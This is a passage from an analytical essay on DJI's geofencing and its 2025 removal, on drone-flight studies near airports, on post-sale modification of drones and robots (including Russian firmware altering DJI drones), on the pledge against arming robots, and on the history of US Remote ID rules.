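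Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the decision. Engadget quotes his view that there was "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing based on risk had contributed significantly to aviation safety. In 2015, while still at DJI, he had called strict geofencing the wrong approach in most instances, but the two positions are probably consistent. The risk-based geofencing he defended was GEO as it worked under him, a graded system in which a pilot could unlock most zones with a phone number. In 2025 he objected to DJI dropping the strict part of that system along with the rest.

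DJI's remaining reason was that no regulator had mandated geofencing in more than ten years. That is true in the United States, where the FAA told Hunterbrook that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers." Regulators may have considered geofencing and judged it a bad idea, or they may have seen no need for a rule while the company that made most of the drones was already geofencing them voluntarily. Hollister put the second possibility to Welsh, who called it a poor argument because a French or American drone would pose the same danger as a Chinese one. Welsh suspected that regulators had seen how complicated a mandate would be.

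Welsh's answer shows why regulators should not have relied on DJI, but not whether they did. Leswing, who expected the industry to handle the problem itself, wrote in 2015 that the stalling of Schumer's bill might therefore not matter. If legislators reasoned the same way, DJI's block kept a rule from becoming law, and the block's removal exposed the lack of one. One journalist's remark is weak evidence for this. Confirming it would require finding an official or legislator who gave DJI's system as a reason for not acting.

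### What the block prevented

*Evaluating Small UAS Near Midair Collision Risk Using AeroScope and ADS-B* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2018) examined whether DJI's geofencing changed where drones flew. Wallace, a professor at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida, and colleagues put an AeroScope, DJI's own receiver, on the roof of a three-storey building near Daytona Beach International Airport for 13 days in May 2018. AeroScope picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller and reads the drone's position from it. It cannot detect other makers' drones.

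The receiver logged 192 flights by 73 drones, and 190 of the flights had a usable location. All 190 were inside a DJI zone. More than 85% were in warning zones, 7.4% (about 14 flights) in authorization zones and 6.3% (about 12) in restricted zones. The researchers concluded that a zone did little to deter pilots unless it restricted the flight. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a second sample in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (2019).

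The conclusion is plausible and counts against the warnings that replaced the block, but the data support it less firmly than the wording suggests. Restricted zones are small and sit on top of airports, where few people live and most would not want to fly, so one would expect fewer flights there even without a geofence. A fair test would compare flights per square kilometre over similar land, or compare DJI drones with drones that had no geofence. AeroScope cannot provide the second comparison because it detects only DJI drones. Flights that the block prevented are also missing from the data, except when someone switched on a drone that could not launch. AOPA reported that two of the detections close to the airport may have been such cases.

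Wallace told AOPA that the team could not work out how or why the remaining flights in restricted zones had taken off. The pilots may have had unlock codes, or their drones may have been running old firmware without the zones. The two explanations have different implications for how well the block worked.

Wallace later led ASSURE's A50 project and is the contact for its successor, A83. Besides identifying makers, both projects measured how often drones flew above the FAA's grid heights, the limits that LAANC uses for automatic approval. A flight above the grid height isn't necessarily illegal, since the FAA can approve more after a closer look. The results, with the 2018 figure for comparison, are these:

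| Place and period | Share of flights above grid height | Share of Remote ID messages above grid height |
|---|---|---|
| Daytona Beach, May 2018 | 21.5% (height when first detected) | not applicable |
| Daytona Beach, February to August 2024 (A50) | 48.1% | 88.6% |
| Columbus, 2023–24 (A50) | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| Terre Haute, 2023–24 (A50) | 26.3% | 38.2% |
| Three A50 airports combined | 42.7% | 61.7% |
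| Several urban areas, to November 2025 (A83) | 58.0%, counted by flight or by message | |

DJI was still blocking flights in the United States throughout the periods covered by the first four rows, and A83 ran mostly after it stopped. Someone who compares 58% with 48.1% or 26.3% may attribute the increase to the removal of geofencing. DroneXL comes close to doing so, writing that DJI's geofencing used to prevent exactly these incursions and is now gone.

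The A50 figures contradict the first half of that claim. With the block in force, more than four flights in ten at the three airports went above the grid height. DJI's zones did not follow the grid, so a drone could comply with DJI's map and still be 200 feet above the FAA's limit. The 2018 Daytona study had recommended that manufacturers match their geofences to the FAA's heights, which implies that DJI had not already done so.

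The second half fails because the two projects measured different things. A83 covered different places from A50, and the share can vary widely between places. In A50, the share at Columbus was twice the share at Terre Haute, a town in the same state, during the same year and under the same DJI rules. A different set of sites could therefore have produced 58% even if no pilot had changed behaviour. The mix of drones that broadcast Remote ID also changed between the projects as owners fitted it to older machines.

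It is unclear whether A83's 58% is a share of flights or of the telemetry messages drones send. A50 counted both, treating a flight as too high if it exceeded the limit at any moment. A long flight at a high altitude sends thousands of messages, so it has far more weight in the message count. Unmanned Airspace reports the 58% as a share of "operations", but introduces it as an analysis of telemetry and elsewhere in the article uses "operations" for shares of telemetry. If the 58% is a share of messages, the comparable A50 figure is 61.7%, and the proportion above the limit fell slightly after DJI removed the block. If it is a share of flights, the comparable figure is 42.7%, and the proportion rose. Neither change would reveal much about geofencing, because the two figures come from different sites.

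At Daytona Beach, the share of flights above grid height rose from 21.5% in 2018 to 48.1% in 2024, although DJI was blocking flights in both years. Some of that rise is probably an artefact, since the earlier study used the drone's height at first detection and A50 used the highest point of the flight. Because the share can more than double while DJI's policy stays the same, it cannot be used to detect the effect of changing that policy.

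Europe offers a better experiment because DJI withdrew the block there country by country over a year. Researchers with receivers in, say, Germany and Estonia could have compared the two between January and June 2024, when German pilots got warnings and Estonian pilots were still blocked. DJI says there has been "no evidence of increased risk" in the EU since the change, but it gives no figures, and the claim is reassuring only if somebody was collecting evidence.

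ASSURE predicted that the removal would probably increase flights into protected areas, but said the effect was unknown because its study had ended before the change. It reasoned that DJI drones are very common and that some pilots already flew over places such as prisons. One flight it logged at Terre Haute started at a fast-food restaurant, crossed the federal prison and continued over the county jail. In July 2024 the receivers also detected two drones in Indianapolis inside a temporary closure for a VIP visit. The researchers thought one was probably the police, and were less sure about the other. DJI's map included prisons and temporary closures at the time, so both cases are evidence that geofencing failed to stop some flights, and that pilots want to fly where it used to stop them.

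Another possible measure is the number of reports the FAA receives from pilots and the public about drones flying where they should not be. The FAA recorded 6,117 between February 2014 and April 2018, about 120 a month, while DJI's geofence was in force. However, these reports are a poor measure of how many drones are flying. Around Daytona Beach, ASSURE counted 21 sighting reports in ten years, but its receivers detected 335 drone flights in the airport's mapped airspace in about seven months. The places with the most drone flights also did not predict where people reported them. A rise in the FAA's totals after January 2025 could therefore mean that more drones were in the wrong place or that more pilots were looking out for them.

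Crop-spraying pilots encountered more drones in 2025, according to AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*. More drones and more farmers using them are likelier causes than DJI's removal of geofencing that year. These pilots fly low over farmland, while DJI's blocks were mostly around airports and sensitive buildings, so drones could generally fly over fields before the change too.

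Wildfires are a better place to look for an effect because DJI's map did cover them, but the change there was smaller than it sounds. DJI had never put a hard lock on those areas because firefighters need to fly their own drones over fires. Pilots could unlock the zones themselves, and after January 2025 they saw a warning instead of an unlocking screen. Any resulting rise in drones over fires could only come from people whom the unlocking screen had deterred.

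### The collision over Los Angeles

In early January 2025, a small DJI drone hit a Canadian Super Scooper firefighting plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, damaging its wing and temporarily grounding it. Hunterbrook dates the collision to 9 January and Moore to 8 January. When DJI announced a few days later that it would stop blocking flights in the United States, many people connected the two events, and the collision became the standard example of what the change would allow.

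It happened while geofencing was still in force. DJI told Hollister that a self-unlocking zone covered the fires, so the zone either did not work or did not apply.

The pilot may have unlocked the zone, which would take a verified account and a few taps and would leave a record of who had done it. Or the drone may never have received the zone, because a temporary closure loads only over an internet connection. Or the collision may have happened outside the zone. Moore thought this likely from the plane's flight path, which appears to have stayed clear of the official flight restrictions that day. In that case, no DJI map based on those restrictions would have stopped the drone. Flying there was still illegal, because the ban on interfering with firefighting applies whether or not the FAA has closed the airspace.

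The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the pilot unlocked the zone, only a hard lock would have helped, and that would also have grounded the fire service's own drones. If the drone lacked the update, DJI could have required a connection before flight, but pilots in places with no signal would then have been unable to fly. If the plane was outside the restrictions, the mistake was in the map, which the authorities supplied.

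The collision also weakens DJI's case for replacing geofencing. The company argued that Remote ID now gave authorities a way to enforce the rules after the fact. But the FAA exempts recreational drones under 250 grams from Remote ID, the drone that hit the plane was in that class, and DJI says it does not know whether it was broadcasting. Investigators recovered the wreckage, and DJI gave the FBI the buyer's email and shipping address. If the drone had only forced the plane to turn back, it would have left no wreckage and quite possibly no signal.

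The case is weak evidence for either side about how much a manufacturer's software can do. Geofencing was still on, so critics of its removal cannot use the case to show what the block prevented. Nor does it support a claim by DJI that blocking is futile, because any pilot with a phone number could unlock the zone over the fires.

### Rule or advice

DJI now says that its system was always "an educational – not an enforcement – tool". That was true for most flights. More than 85% of the Daytona flights took place in zones where the drone only gave a warning. In an authorization zone, anyone could fly after identifying themselves. But in a restricted zone, like the one that affected the roofer beside the runway, the drone would not fly. This made the restriction harder to break than most laws, which punish violations but don't physically prevent them. DJI used to present the system as enforcement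 too. Hunterbrook reproduces a DJI briefing slide that promoted it as protection for sensitive sites.

A determined pilot could still get past the geofence with tin foil. The rule therefore mainly restricted careless and law-abiding pilots, including those who already had the FAA's approval, and did little to stop people with bad intentions. DJI makes this point in its own defence, and it is fair but incomplete. Careless pilots probably cause most of the problems near airports, so a rule that stops only them can still prevent accidents.

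The withdrawal is harder to interpret. Welsh described the regulators' attitude as: "You chose to do it. Therefore, you can choose to remove it." On one reading, the withdrawal shows how much control DJI had, since a company in Shenzhen changed what most American drones would do over airports without needing anyone's consent. On another, DJI was not exercising power, because it had no duty to block flights and was only ending a voluntary service.

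Both describe the same fact. Any manufacturer without a legal duty can drop a safety feature. When a company with one per cent of the drones does so, hardly anyone notices, and nobody would say that it had changed the rules of the air. De facto control requires both the lack of a legal duty and a large share of the drones, and DJI had both in American airspace.

The geofence clearly passes the choice test for de facto control, since other makers sold drones without it and DJI removed it with no legal consequence. It is less clear that DJI acted voluntarily. Schumer's bill was pending when DJI launched GEO in 2015, but there was no comparable threat when the company chose its first zones in 2013. Welsh said that regulators had not directly asked for the 2025 removal, though government agencies that flew the drones had. The geofence does badly on adoption by others. DJI restricted its own drones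 for more than ten years without creating a norm that lasted after it stopped. 3D Robotics followed the same course for its own reasons, but Wallace and colleagues noted in 2018 that geofencing was not an industry-wide standard, and the FAA never adopted it.

During that period, though, DJI kept a strict setting that many customers disliked. Welsh told Hollister that if a car refused to go where its driver had permission to drive, people would switch brands or complain loudly. DJI's customers complained from the early days, but nearly all the identifiable drones that ASSURE logged in 2023 and 2024 were DJI's. A maker with stronger rivals probably could not have kept such a setting for so long.

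## Safety limits changed after sale

DJI's January 2025 update showed that a maker can change a machine after selling it. The dominance argument requires that a maker can also keep a limit in place even if the machine's new owner wants to remove it, which is harder.

Four groups make post-sale modifications, and the law treats them differently:

| Who makes the change | Example | Who is legally responsible |
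|---|---|---|
| The maker, through an update or required activation | DJI restricts flight until the owner logs in | The maker, which in the EU must keep the product compliant |
| The owner | A hobbyist removes a drone's height limit | The owner, as the person operating the machine |
| A third party selling altered software or parts | A workshop raises a robot's top speed for a client | The workshop, which in the EU takes on the maker's duties from January 2027 if the change is substantial |
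| An armed force | Soldiers mount a rifle on a four-legged robot | The state, under the laws of war, since civil product rules mostly exempt military equipment |

Makers' contracts shift responsibility towards the buyer. Under Unitree's online shop terms, people who use its robot dogs accept responsibility for their actions and all the consequences. Unitree's *Terms & Policies* void the warranty if a customer modifies the robot or opens its shell without permission. Such terms may decide who pays for a repair, but they don't prevent modifications and can't cancel the maker's legal duties.

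### The law on tampering and modification

The American Remote ID rule, Part 89 of the federal aviation regulations, requires producers to design and build drones in a way that makes the Remote ID function harder to tamper with. The drones must also not take off if their Remote ID equipment isn't working. A producer has not necessarily broken the rule when a skilled person manages to alter a drone, because producers only have to make tampering harder. Pilots have a separate duty not to fly without a working signal where the rule requires one.

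The tamper clause does not cover a height limit or geofence that the manufacturer chose to add. An owner who removes DJI's altitude cap but keeps the drone broadcasting has not breached the clause, although flying above the legal height would still be illegal.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing violations. The local, state and tribal police forces that GAO contacted for its 2024 review knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA has since built an interface that gives authorised users drone registration data. In March 2026 it also showed police an application for looking up drones flying nearby, though this won't show a drone whose owner has disabled its Remote ID signal.

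The EU will soon have a broader rule for robots. Its Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine already on the market will count as its manufacturer, and will have to assess the risks and declare that the machine complies. A physical or digital change is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and dealing with that risk requires either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength.

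If a warehouse hires an engineering firm to make its humanoid robots walk faster, and the robots then need scanners wired into their safety controls to stop in time, the firm legally becomes their manufacturer. If a hobbyist makes the same change to a robot at home, nobody takes on the manufacturer's duties, because the regulation exempts non-professionals who modify their own machines for their own use. The regulation also excludes machines specially designed for military or police work. New machines will have to collect evidence of any intervention, lawful or not, in the software their compliance depends on, so an inspector should be able to tell later that someone changed it.

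### What owners lost by refusing in 2017

In May 2017 DJI announced that owners would have to log in to their accounts once, over an internet connection, after updating its app or a drone's firmware. DJI (2017) warned that if owners installed the upcoming firmware and did not log in, they would lose live video from the camera, and the drone would fly only within a 50-metre radius and up to 30 metres high.

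DJI already required buyers to activate a new drone before its first flight, and it presented the login as a continuation of that practice. Countries were adopting different rules, and the login would let DJI apply the right geofencing limits and height ceilings in each one. Although the limits did not change, owners reacted with "confusion and annoyance," according to Schroth (2017) in *DJI to Tie Functionality to Drone Activation Process*.

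DJI had tied the restrictions to the new firmware and to future versions of the app, so an owner could at first refuse them by installing neither, apparently keeping the drone as it was but going without later fixes. Three months later, DJI removed that option for the Spark, a $500 drone launched that May. *DJI Spark Drones Won't Work Without This Crucial Update* (Vanian, 2017) reports that owners had to install an update or the drone would stop working. The update changed how the battery supplied power in flight. Some Sparks had fallen out of the sky in July, though it was unclear whether the update was meant to fix that. Vanian contrasted the policy with Apple's, whose products keep working when their owners skip an update.

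Grounding Spark drones that lacked the update is easy to defend if the update fixed a dangerous fault. But the same method can enforce any limit. That summer, according to DroneLife (2017), hackers were looking for ways past DJI's no-fly zones and height limit, some for the challenge and some in protest. The Verge's *DJI drones can get past no-fly zones* reported that a Russian software company was selling consumers modifications to do this. DJI released firmware for all its drones and promised more updates against unauthorised modifications, but DroneLife doubted that this would stop the modifications.

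DJI also used its app to stop users from removing safety limits. After *The New York Times* reported that researchers had found a security weakness in one of DJI's consumer apps, the company replied that the app's update function served a safety purpose. According to the statement in DroneXL's *DJI’s response to the security weakness reported in the NY Times*, DJI's systems looked for apps that someone had altered to remove geofencing or height limits. They told the user to download the official version from DJI's website, and disabled the altered app if the user refused.

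The researchers and DJI could both be right. A company that can make customers replace the software on their phones can enforce safety limits, and its customers have to trust whoever controls that process.

DJI's login rules depend on the country. *Application Activation and Aircraft Binding*, DJI's guide for developers of other companies' apps, requires users in China to log in at least every three months and to tie each aircraft to an account. If they don't, they face the same restrictions as in the 2017 notice. Outside China, the apps activate without a login. The reason is probably that China has required drone owners to register under their real names since 2017. If so, DJI's strictest control over its customers results from a government rule, as the rival view would predict.

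### Altered firmware in the war in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine made altering drones an organised service. Both armies fly DJI drones, which they typically obtain through third parties, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*.

The best-documented case is a Russian firmware called 1001. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, a volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released it in the summer of 2023 for DJI's Mavic 3 and later adapted it for other models. It removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and switched off the identification signal that DJI's AeroScope receivers pick up. It also let the drone fly without satellite positioning, which protects it from faked GPS signals. The Record adds that altered drones can use larger batteries.

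According to Shakirov, nobody can return a drone to its original state after the installation. DJI countered the hobbyists of 2017 with its next update, but updates presumably have no effect on these drones.

By August 2024, more than 400 service centres across Russia and near the front were installing 1001. That month the volunteers claimed 90,000 altered drones, a figure that rose to about 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May. DroneXL (2024) reports that the military analyst Samuel Bendett doubted the 90,000 figure, which outsiders cannot verify. Shakirov thinks the claims are not far-fetched, since they work out at roughly 500 drones a day, or one or two per centre. That calculation shows only that the centres could have done the work, and volunteers who depend on public support have a reason to exaggerate.

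If the 250,000 figure is right, it equals about 30% of all the drones Americans had registered by late 2025. Far fewer would be flying at any one time, because drones at the front don't last long.

DJI had suspended sales in both countries more than a year before 1001 appeared. Its spokesman told Fortune (2022) in April 2022 that the aim was to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat. That November, DJI (2022) said it also refused to customise drones for fighting and gave no after-sales service to any it identified as used in combat. Distributors had to certify that they would not sell to customers who clearly planned such use, and DJI would stop doing business with any that did. These measures apply to DJI's own sales and repairs, so they do little about a drone that someone buys in another country and carries to the front.

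DJI also wrote that it "cannot influence how our drones are being used once they leave our control." This is hard to accept as a general claim, because in 2017 the company threatened to disable every Spark whose owner skipped an update. It is much closer to the truth for drones used by soldiers, who don't need to connect them to DJI's servers and can take them to a workshop.

Russian soldiers who escaped DJI's control came to depend on another supplier. The volunteers do not publish the 1001 software. They give the service centres laptops that receive it from a central server, apparently to keep it away from civilians and the Ukrainians. Like DJI, whoever runs the servers can withhold the software from people they disapprove of. In 2025 unknown attackers broke into the servers, and the volunteers told the centres to stop using the laptops until further notice. Shakirov estimated that the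 pause could hold up 500 to 560 drones a day. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024) had claimed a similar attack in February 2024 on software that Russians used to alter DJI drones.

### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree signed an open letter against weaponising general-purpose robots. They had spent much of the previous year discussing the problem, according to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022). All of them make robots except Open Robotics, which develops software.

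ANYbotics, one of the signers, has the full text of *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* on its website. The signers pledged not to weaponise their robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

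These commitments apply only to the signers, not to a customer who mounts a rifle on one of their robots, and the letter sets no penalty for a signer who breaks them. Software that prevented a robot from running with a weapon attached would at least restrict buyers until someone removed that limit, but the signers promised only to explore such features. They wrote that their commitment was not enough and asked policymakers to prohibit misuse.

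People armed Unitree's robots both before and after the company signed the letter. Air Force Times (2022) doubted that anyone would abide by it and pointed to a video from that July of a Unitree robot firing a weapon, reportedly armed by a Russian hoverbike manufacturer. According to Wikipedia's *Unitree Robotics*, US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from one of the company's robots in 2023.

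In May 2024, CNN reported on drills in which the Chinese and Cambodian armies used a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back. A soldier steered it remotely, and it led infantry into a simulated building. Unitree's brand name was clearly visible on the robot, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*. War on the Rocks identifies the model as Unitree's B1. It also describes a July 2025 training exercise at a vocational college in Chongqing in which Unitree machines carried rifles and rocket launchers.

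ThePrint (2024) reported that Unitree denied supplying the Chinese army. According to War on the Rocks, Unitree stated in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. If so, Unitree may have kept to the wording of the pledge while others armed its robots.

Younten (2026), in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, reports that Chinese ground forces stationed opposite India have fielded modified Unitree Go2 robots since 2024, mostly to carry supplies and to scout. Most of the mounted weapons are on another machine, the Robot Wolf. Much of the army's use of Unitree robots may therefore fall outside the pledge, which concerns weapons and leaves open whether a maker may sell robots that carry an army's ammunition. Younten relies on Chinese state media and official army accounts, which show the exercises that the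 army wants people to see. They are therefore better evidence that soldiers arm such robots than of how many they have armed.

Younten also writes, citing another source, that Unitree confirmed supplying technology to army units through universities with military links. This is hard to reconcile with the company's denial. Unitree may have sold robots to universities, and the army may then have obtained them there. The promise to review customers "when possible" matters most in such a case, because a buyer can state its purpose truthfully without revealing where the robot will end up.

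Unitree, which signed the letter, accounted for over 60% of four-legged robot sales worldwide in 2023, according to War on the Rocks. Even a maker that large did not keep its robots from being armed. Ghost Robotics, an American maker that did not sign the letter, supplies US special forces, as Martina reported for Reuters in 2026.

American authorities have directed their response at the maker. In May 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked three US agencies to investigate Unitree's part in China's military plans. Martina reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon put the company on its list of Chinese military companies, while Unitree maintained that its robots are for civilian use. A maker that cannot control its robots after sale may still face consequences for what others do with them, which gives it a reason to choose its customers carefully.

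### How well the makers' software resists outsiders

DJI has published evidence that its newer products are hard to alter. OnDefend, an American security firm, tested two units each of the consumer Air 3S and the commercial Matrice 4E, with their controllers and apps, from October 2025 to March 2026. The firm bought the consumer drones without telling DJI and took the commercial ones from a dealer's existing stock, which made it harder for DJI to supply specially prepared units.

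OnDefend's *DJI Security Assessment* (2026) lists ten low-risk findings, none of medium risk or higher, and thirteen observations that did not amount to vulnerabilities. The testers found no hidden backdoor and no practical way to hijack the drones. They could not unlock the controllers or modify their firmware.

DJI authorised the tests and commissioned the audit from OnDefend. Drone News Africa's *DJI drones tested for security integrity* (2026) quotes DJI's Welsh asking the FCC to consider the results in the company's appeal against its place on the Covered List. OnDefend's client therefore had a strong interest in a good result. Buying the drones without notice guards against interference with the hardware, but OnDefend could still be under pressure when judging how serious each finding is.

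The audit covers less of the question of who can change a drone's limits than its conclusion about "weaponization" suggests. It was designed around worries about data leaving the United States, hidden access and hijacking. The firmware result concerns the handheld controllers, and neither drone tested is the Mavic 3, the model that Russian volunteers altered first. OnDefend also cautions that a single assessment cannot provide assurance about the future, and recommends full tests of every new firmware version. During the audit, the testers reported that drones shared a default Wi-Fi password, and DJI fixed this with a firmware update, so the software in use was no longer quite what they had first examined.

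Three months after the audit came out, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE listed a critical flaw in some DJI drones, including the small Neo. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026), someone with access to the drone's internal network or USB connection could stop it from recording its flights and might also block later firmware updates. The effect would survive a factory reset. An outsider might therefore be able to stop DJI from updating a drone it had sold, without writing replacement firmware.

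In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in several of Unitree's four-legged and humanoid robots that let a person nearby take full control of them. They warned that one compromised robot could spread the attack to others within range. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would release the fixes as updates. The same year, researchers at the security firm Alias Robotics found that Unitree's G1 humanoid regularly sent data about itself to outside servers without notifying its owner.

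If a passer-by can take over a robot, its safety limits hold only as long as nobody nearby wants to break them. If a robot reports to a distant server and accepts updates over the same connection, its maker has a means of controlling it that the owner may not know about. Unitree's robots could have both problems.

### Which users remain under the maker's control

Most civilian drone owners probably remain under the manufacturer's control after sale. They use the official app, connect it to the internet and accept updates, which lets DJI add a login, withhold video or remove a geofence. Owners who stopped doing this would lose the fixes, the warranty and the convenience. In the United States, DJI's ability to change its drones now also depends on the government, since updates to drones on the Covered List need a waiver from the FCC.

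Determined owners have been able to remove limits on many models, though they may have to do so again when DJI responds. It is hard to know how many do this, because Remote ID surveys miss drones that aren't broadcasting. DJI told *The New York Times* that its drones for government agencies take software only through an offline process, so an agency can presumably leave a new restriction uninstalled for as long as it can do without the rest of the update.

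Makers have the least control over armed forces, because they have workshops, a strong motive to change the machine, and little concern about losing a warranty. A maker's limits therefore hold best among people who had no great wish to break them. That is enough for a height cap but not for a ban on weapons, which is aimed at buyers who have decided to arm the machine.

Humanoid robots may have a larger share of users who alter them than drones do. Laboratories are among the main buyers at present, and many buy a robot to reprogram it. Default limits matter less to them than to a family with a drone. If humanoids move into shops and homes, the share of owners who leave the software alone should rise. The EU's rule on substantial modification will give professional users in Europe a further reason to leave it alone, because a business that alters a robot's safety functions may become its manufacturer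 under the rule.

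## Which drone safety features became law

Drone owners are bound by the limits the maker chose unless they modify the software. The fourth premise of the dominance argument is that regulators and standards bodies adopt those limits, which would bind rival makers too. DJI (2025) says it was the first to fit height limits, geofencing and Remote ID, and each now has a counterpart in some country's law. But a law passed after a feature appeared may not copy it, so the version the law requires matters as well as when it was passed.

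### Height limits

The EU's 120-metre height limit for the lightest drones made compulsory a feature that DJI had fitted voluntarily, but the number did not come from DJI. The FAA had been asking model-aircraft hobbyists to stay below 400 feet (122 metres) since a 1981 advisory circular, 25 years before DJI was founded.

American law applies the 400-foot ceiling to the pilot, so a maker may sell a drone that can climb much higher. ASSURE's A50 study detected flights above the ceiling. At most, then, Europe could have taken from makers the idea of building the limit into the drone. Even that is doubtful, because a drone already measures its height in order to hover, and anyone drafting a product rule could see that software might stop the climb at a chosen height.

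### Geofencing and geo-awareness

The United States requires neither function. The EU requires geo-awareness in some classes of drone, but not the lightest. These drones must be able to load official data on restricted areas and warn the pilot of a likely breach. A maker may add software that keeps the drone out, as long as it works smoothly with the flight controls and the pilot can tell when it is acting.

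Since 2015, DJI's system had warned pilots in some zones and blocked flights in others. The EU made warnings compulsory and left blocking up to manufacturers. It also moved the mapping of zones from the company to the member states, so manufacturers no longer decide whether the required alert covers a power station or prison.

The order in which DJI dropped its European blocks also suggests that the company was following the authorities. DJI says it began with countries whose official maps met the technical standards, so its timetable depended partly on when governments had usable maps.

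The dominance argument could still be right about where the idea came from. By the time European officials adopted the regulation, they had seen DJI's warning zones for more than three years, and they may have borrowed from them. But the dates also fit a simpler explanation, that aviation authorities have always published maps of closed airspace and wanted pilots to see them. A drafting document that cites DJI's zones as the model would be much better evidence than the dates.

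### Who thought of Remote ID

The history of Remote ID is much better documented, and Congress asked for it before DJI launched it. A 2016 statute required the FAA to bring industry together to develop standards for identifying drone operators remotely, and to issue regulations or guidance based on them. The FAA's final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), cites that statute as part of its legal basis.

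DJI published a white paper on electronic identification in March 2017. Its launch announcement (DJI, 2017) describes the paper as a response to growing calls from governments. By April the company had receivers at two international airports, and in October it launched the system in Brussels as AeroScope. In *We Strongly Support Drone Remote ID But Not Like This*, published in January 2020, DJI wrote that it may have been the first to deploy Remote ID, "but it wasn't our idea". DJI later claimed to have been the first to operate the technology, which is consistent with its 2020 statement.

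AeroScope reads a signal that researchers usually call DroneID. The drone adds packets of identifying data to its radio link with the controller. According to DJI, these can include a serial or registration number, the drone's location, altitude, speed and direction, the take-off point and the operator's location. A receiver within range, which DJI gives as up to 5 kilometres, plots the data on a map. Drone owners needed no extra equipment, and DJI invited other makers to configure their drones the same way.

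The packets also contain a code tied to the buyer's DJI account. Bender (2022) explains in *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted* that DJI could use this code to look up a pilot's name and email address, and might give them to police on request. DJI told The Verge in 2022 that it encrypted the signals. But security researcher Kevin Finisterre showed that one model's signals were readable, and Bender confirmed this for both radio systems in DJI's newer drones. Anyone with suitable equipment could therefore read a pilot's position.

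### The committees

Two committees shaped the American rule, and DJI took part in both without running either.

The FAA convened an advisory committee on Remote ID, which reported in December 2017. *Not Like This*, AirScope's repost of DJI's objections, names DJI's Brendan Schulman as one of the committee's 74 members. By DJI's count, three-quarters of the members represented police, telecoms companies, airports, security vendors and others who stood to gain from Remote ID, and fewer than 7% (at most five people) would mainly have borne the burden.

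Accounts differ on what this committee recommended. DJI describes a consensus that drones flying under existing rules should broadcast by radio, with internet reporting as an optional alternative. ASSURE, citing the committee's report, writes that the committee did not reach consensus on its final recommendations and that the choice between the two methods was a central dispute. NBAA (2020), the American business aviation association, complained that the FAA had not adopted the committee's suggestions, so the members must have agreed on some points. Probably many of them favoured broadcasting and others dissented, and DJI had an interest in calling this a consensus.

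The technical work went to ASTM International, a standards body whose committee F38 deals with unmanned aircraft. Maxwell (2022), writing for ASTM, reports that ASTM assembled a Remote ID work group about six months after the FAA committee's report. Gabriel Cox, an engineer at Intel, chaired the group, which published the first version of its standard, F3411, in December 2019.

DJI was an active participant and gave a demonstration at a 2018 F38 meeting where three Remote ID systems were shown, according to Virginia Tech's *Drone integration moves forward, one industry standard at a time* (2018). DJI also wrote that it had worked with others in the industry for 18 months on an open standard. Other companies were just as involved. Wing (2019) reported that eight companies, not including DJI, tested the draft around San Francisco International Airport in September 2019: Wing, AirMap, AiRXOS,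 ANRA, Kittyhawk, Skyward, Uber and UASidekick. These were service suppliers, which exchange flight data over the internet, and several might have sold such services if the FAA had required them.

Two months later, DJI demonstrated its preferred approach at a symposium of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Its drones identified themselves in the proposed ASTM format, according to WhiteFox (2019), the security company that verified the signals. DJI said that a software update could let most drones transmit these signals through their existing Wi-Fi and Bluetooth antennas, and that ordinary smartphones could receive them.

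No law yet required the ASTM format when DJI adopted it, and DJI already had a working format of its own in millions of dollars' worth of receivers and drones. If DJI could have imposed that format on the industry, it would have had little reason to switch. It probably judged that regulators and rivals would never accept a signal controlled by one Chinese manufacturer, and preferred an open standard it had helped to write.

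### The FAA's proposal and DJI's objections

On the last day of 2019, the FAA proposed a rule that DJI disliked. *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019) would have required drones to send their identity and position over the internet to private service suppliers. Fully equipped drones would also have broadcast by radio, while a "limited" category would have used only the internet.

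DJI compared the plan to legally requiring every car to connect to a private tracking service. It objected that a supplier's technical failure could ground much of the fleet, that thousands of existing drones and model aircraft had no internet connection, and that the rule would effectively outlaw drones assembled from kits. The company also argued that storing flight records for at least six months intruded on pilots' privacy.

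DJI's argument about cost was weaker. It estimated that subscription fees would start at $5 a month and add about 20% a year to the average user's costs, which implies a drone worth about $300. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C_TEC Comments on Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems NPRM* cited the FAA's proposal, in which subscriptions to the comparable LAANC service ran from nothing to $5 a month. DJI had started from the top of that range, arguing that Remote ID services would be more complex. The Chamber expected competition between suppliers to push prices down.

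After receiving about 53,000 comments, many from recreational flyers, the FAA abandoned internet reporting, acknowledging public opposition and technical problems that it had not foreseen. AIAA's *FAA UAS Rules Excludes Network Remote ID* (2021) lists security, privacy, connectivity and regulatory difficulties among the agency's reasons. The final rule also introduced the add-on module, which addressed DJI's complaint about grounding older drones, and cut the estimated net cost over ten years from about $582 million to $227 million.

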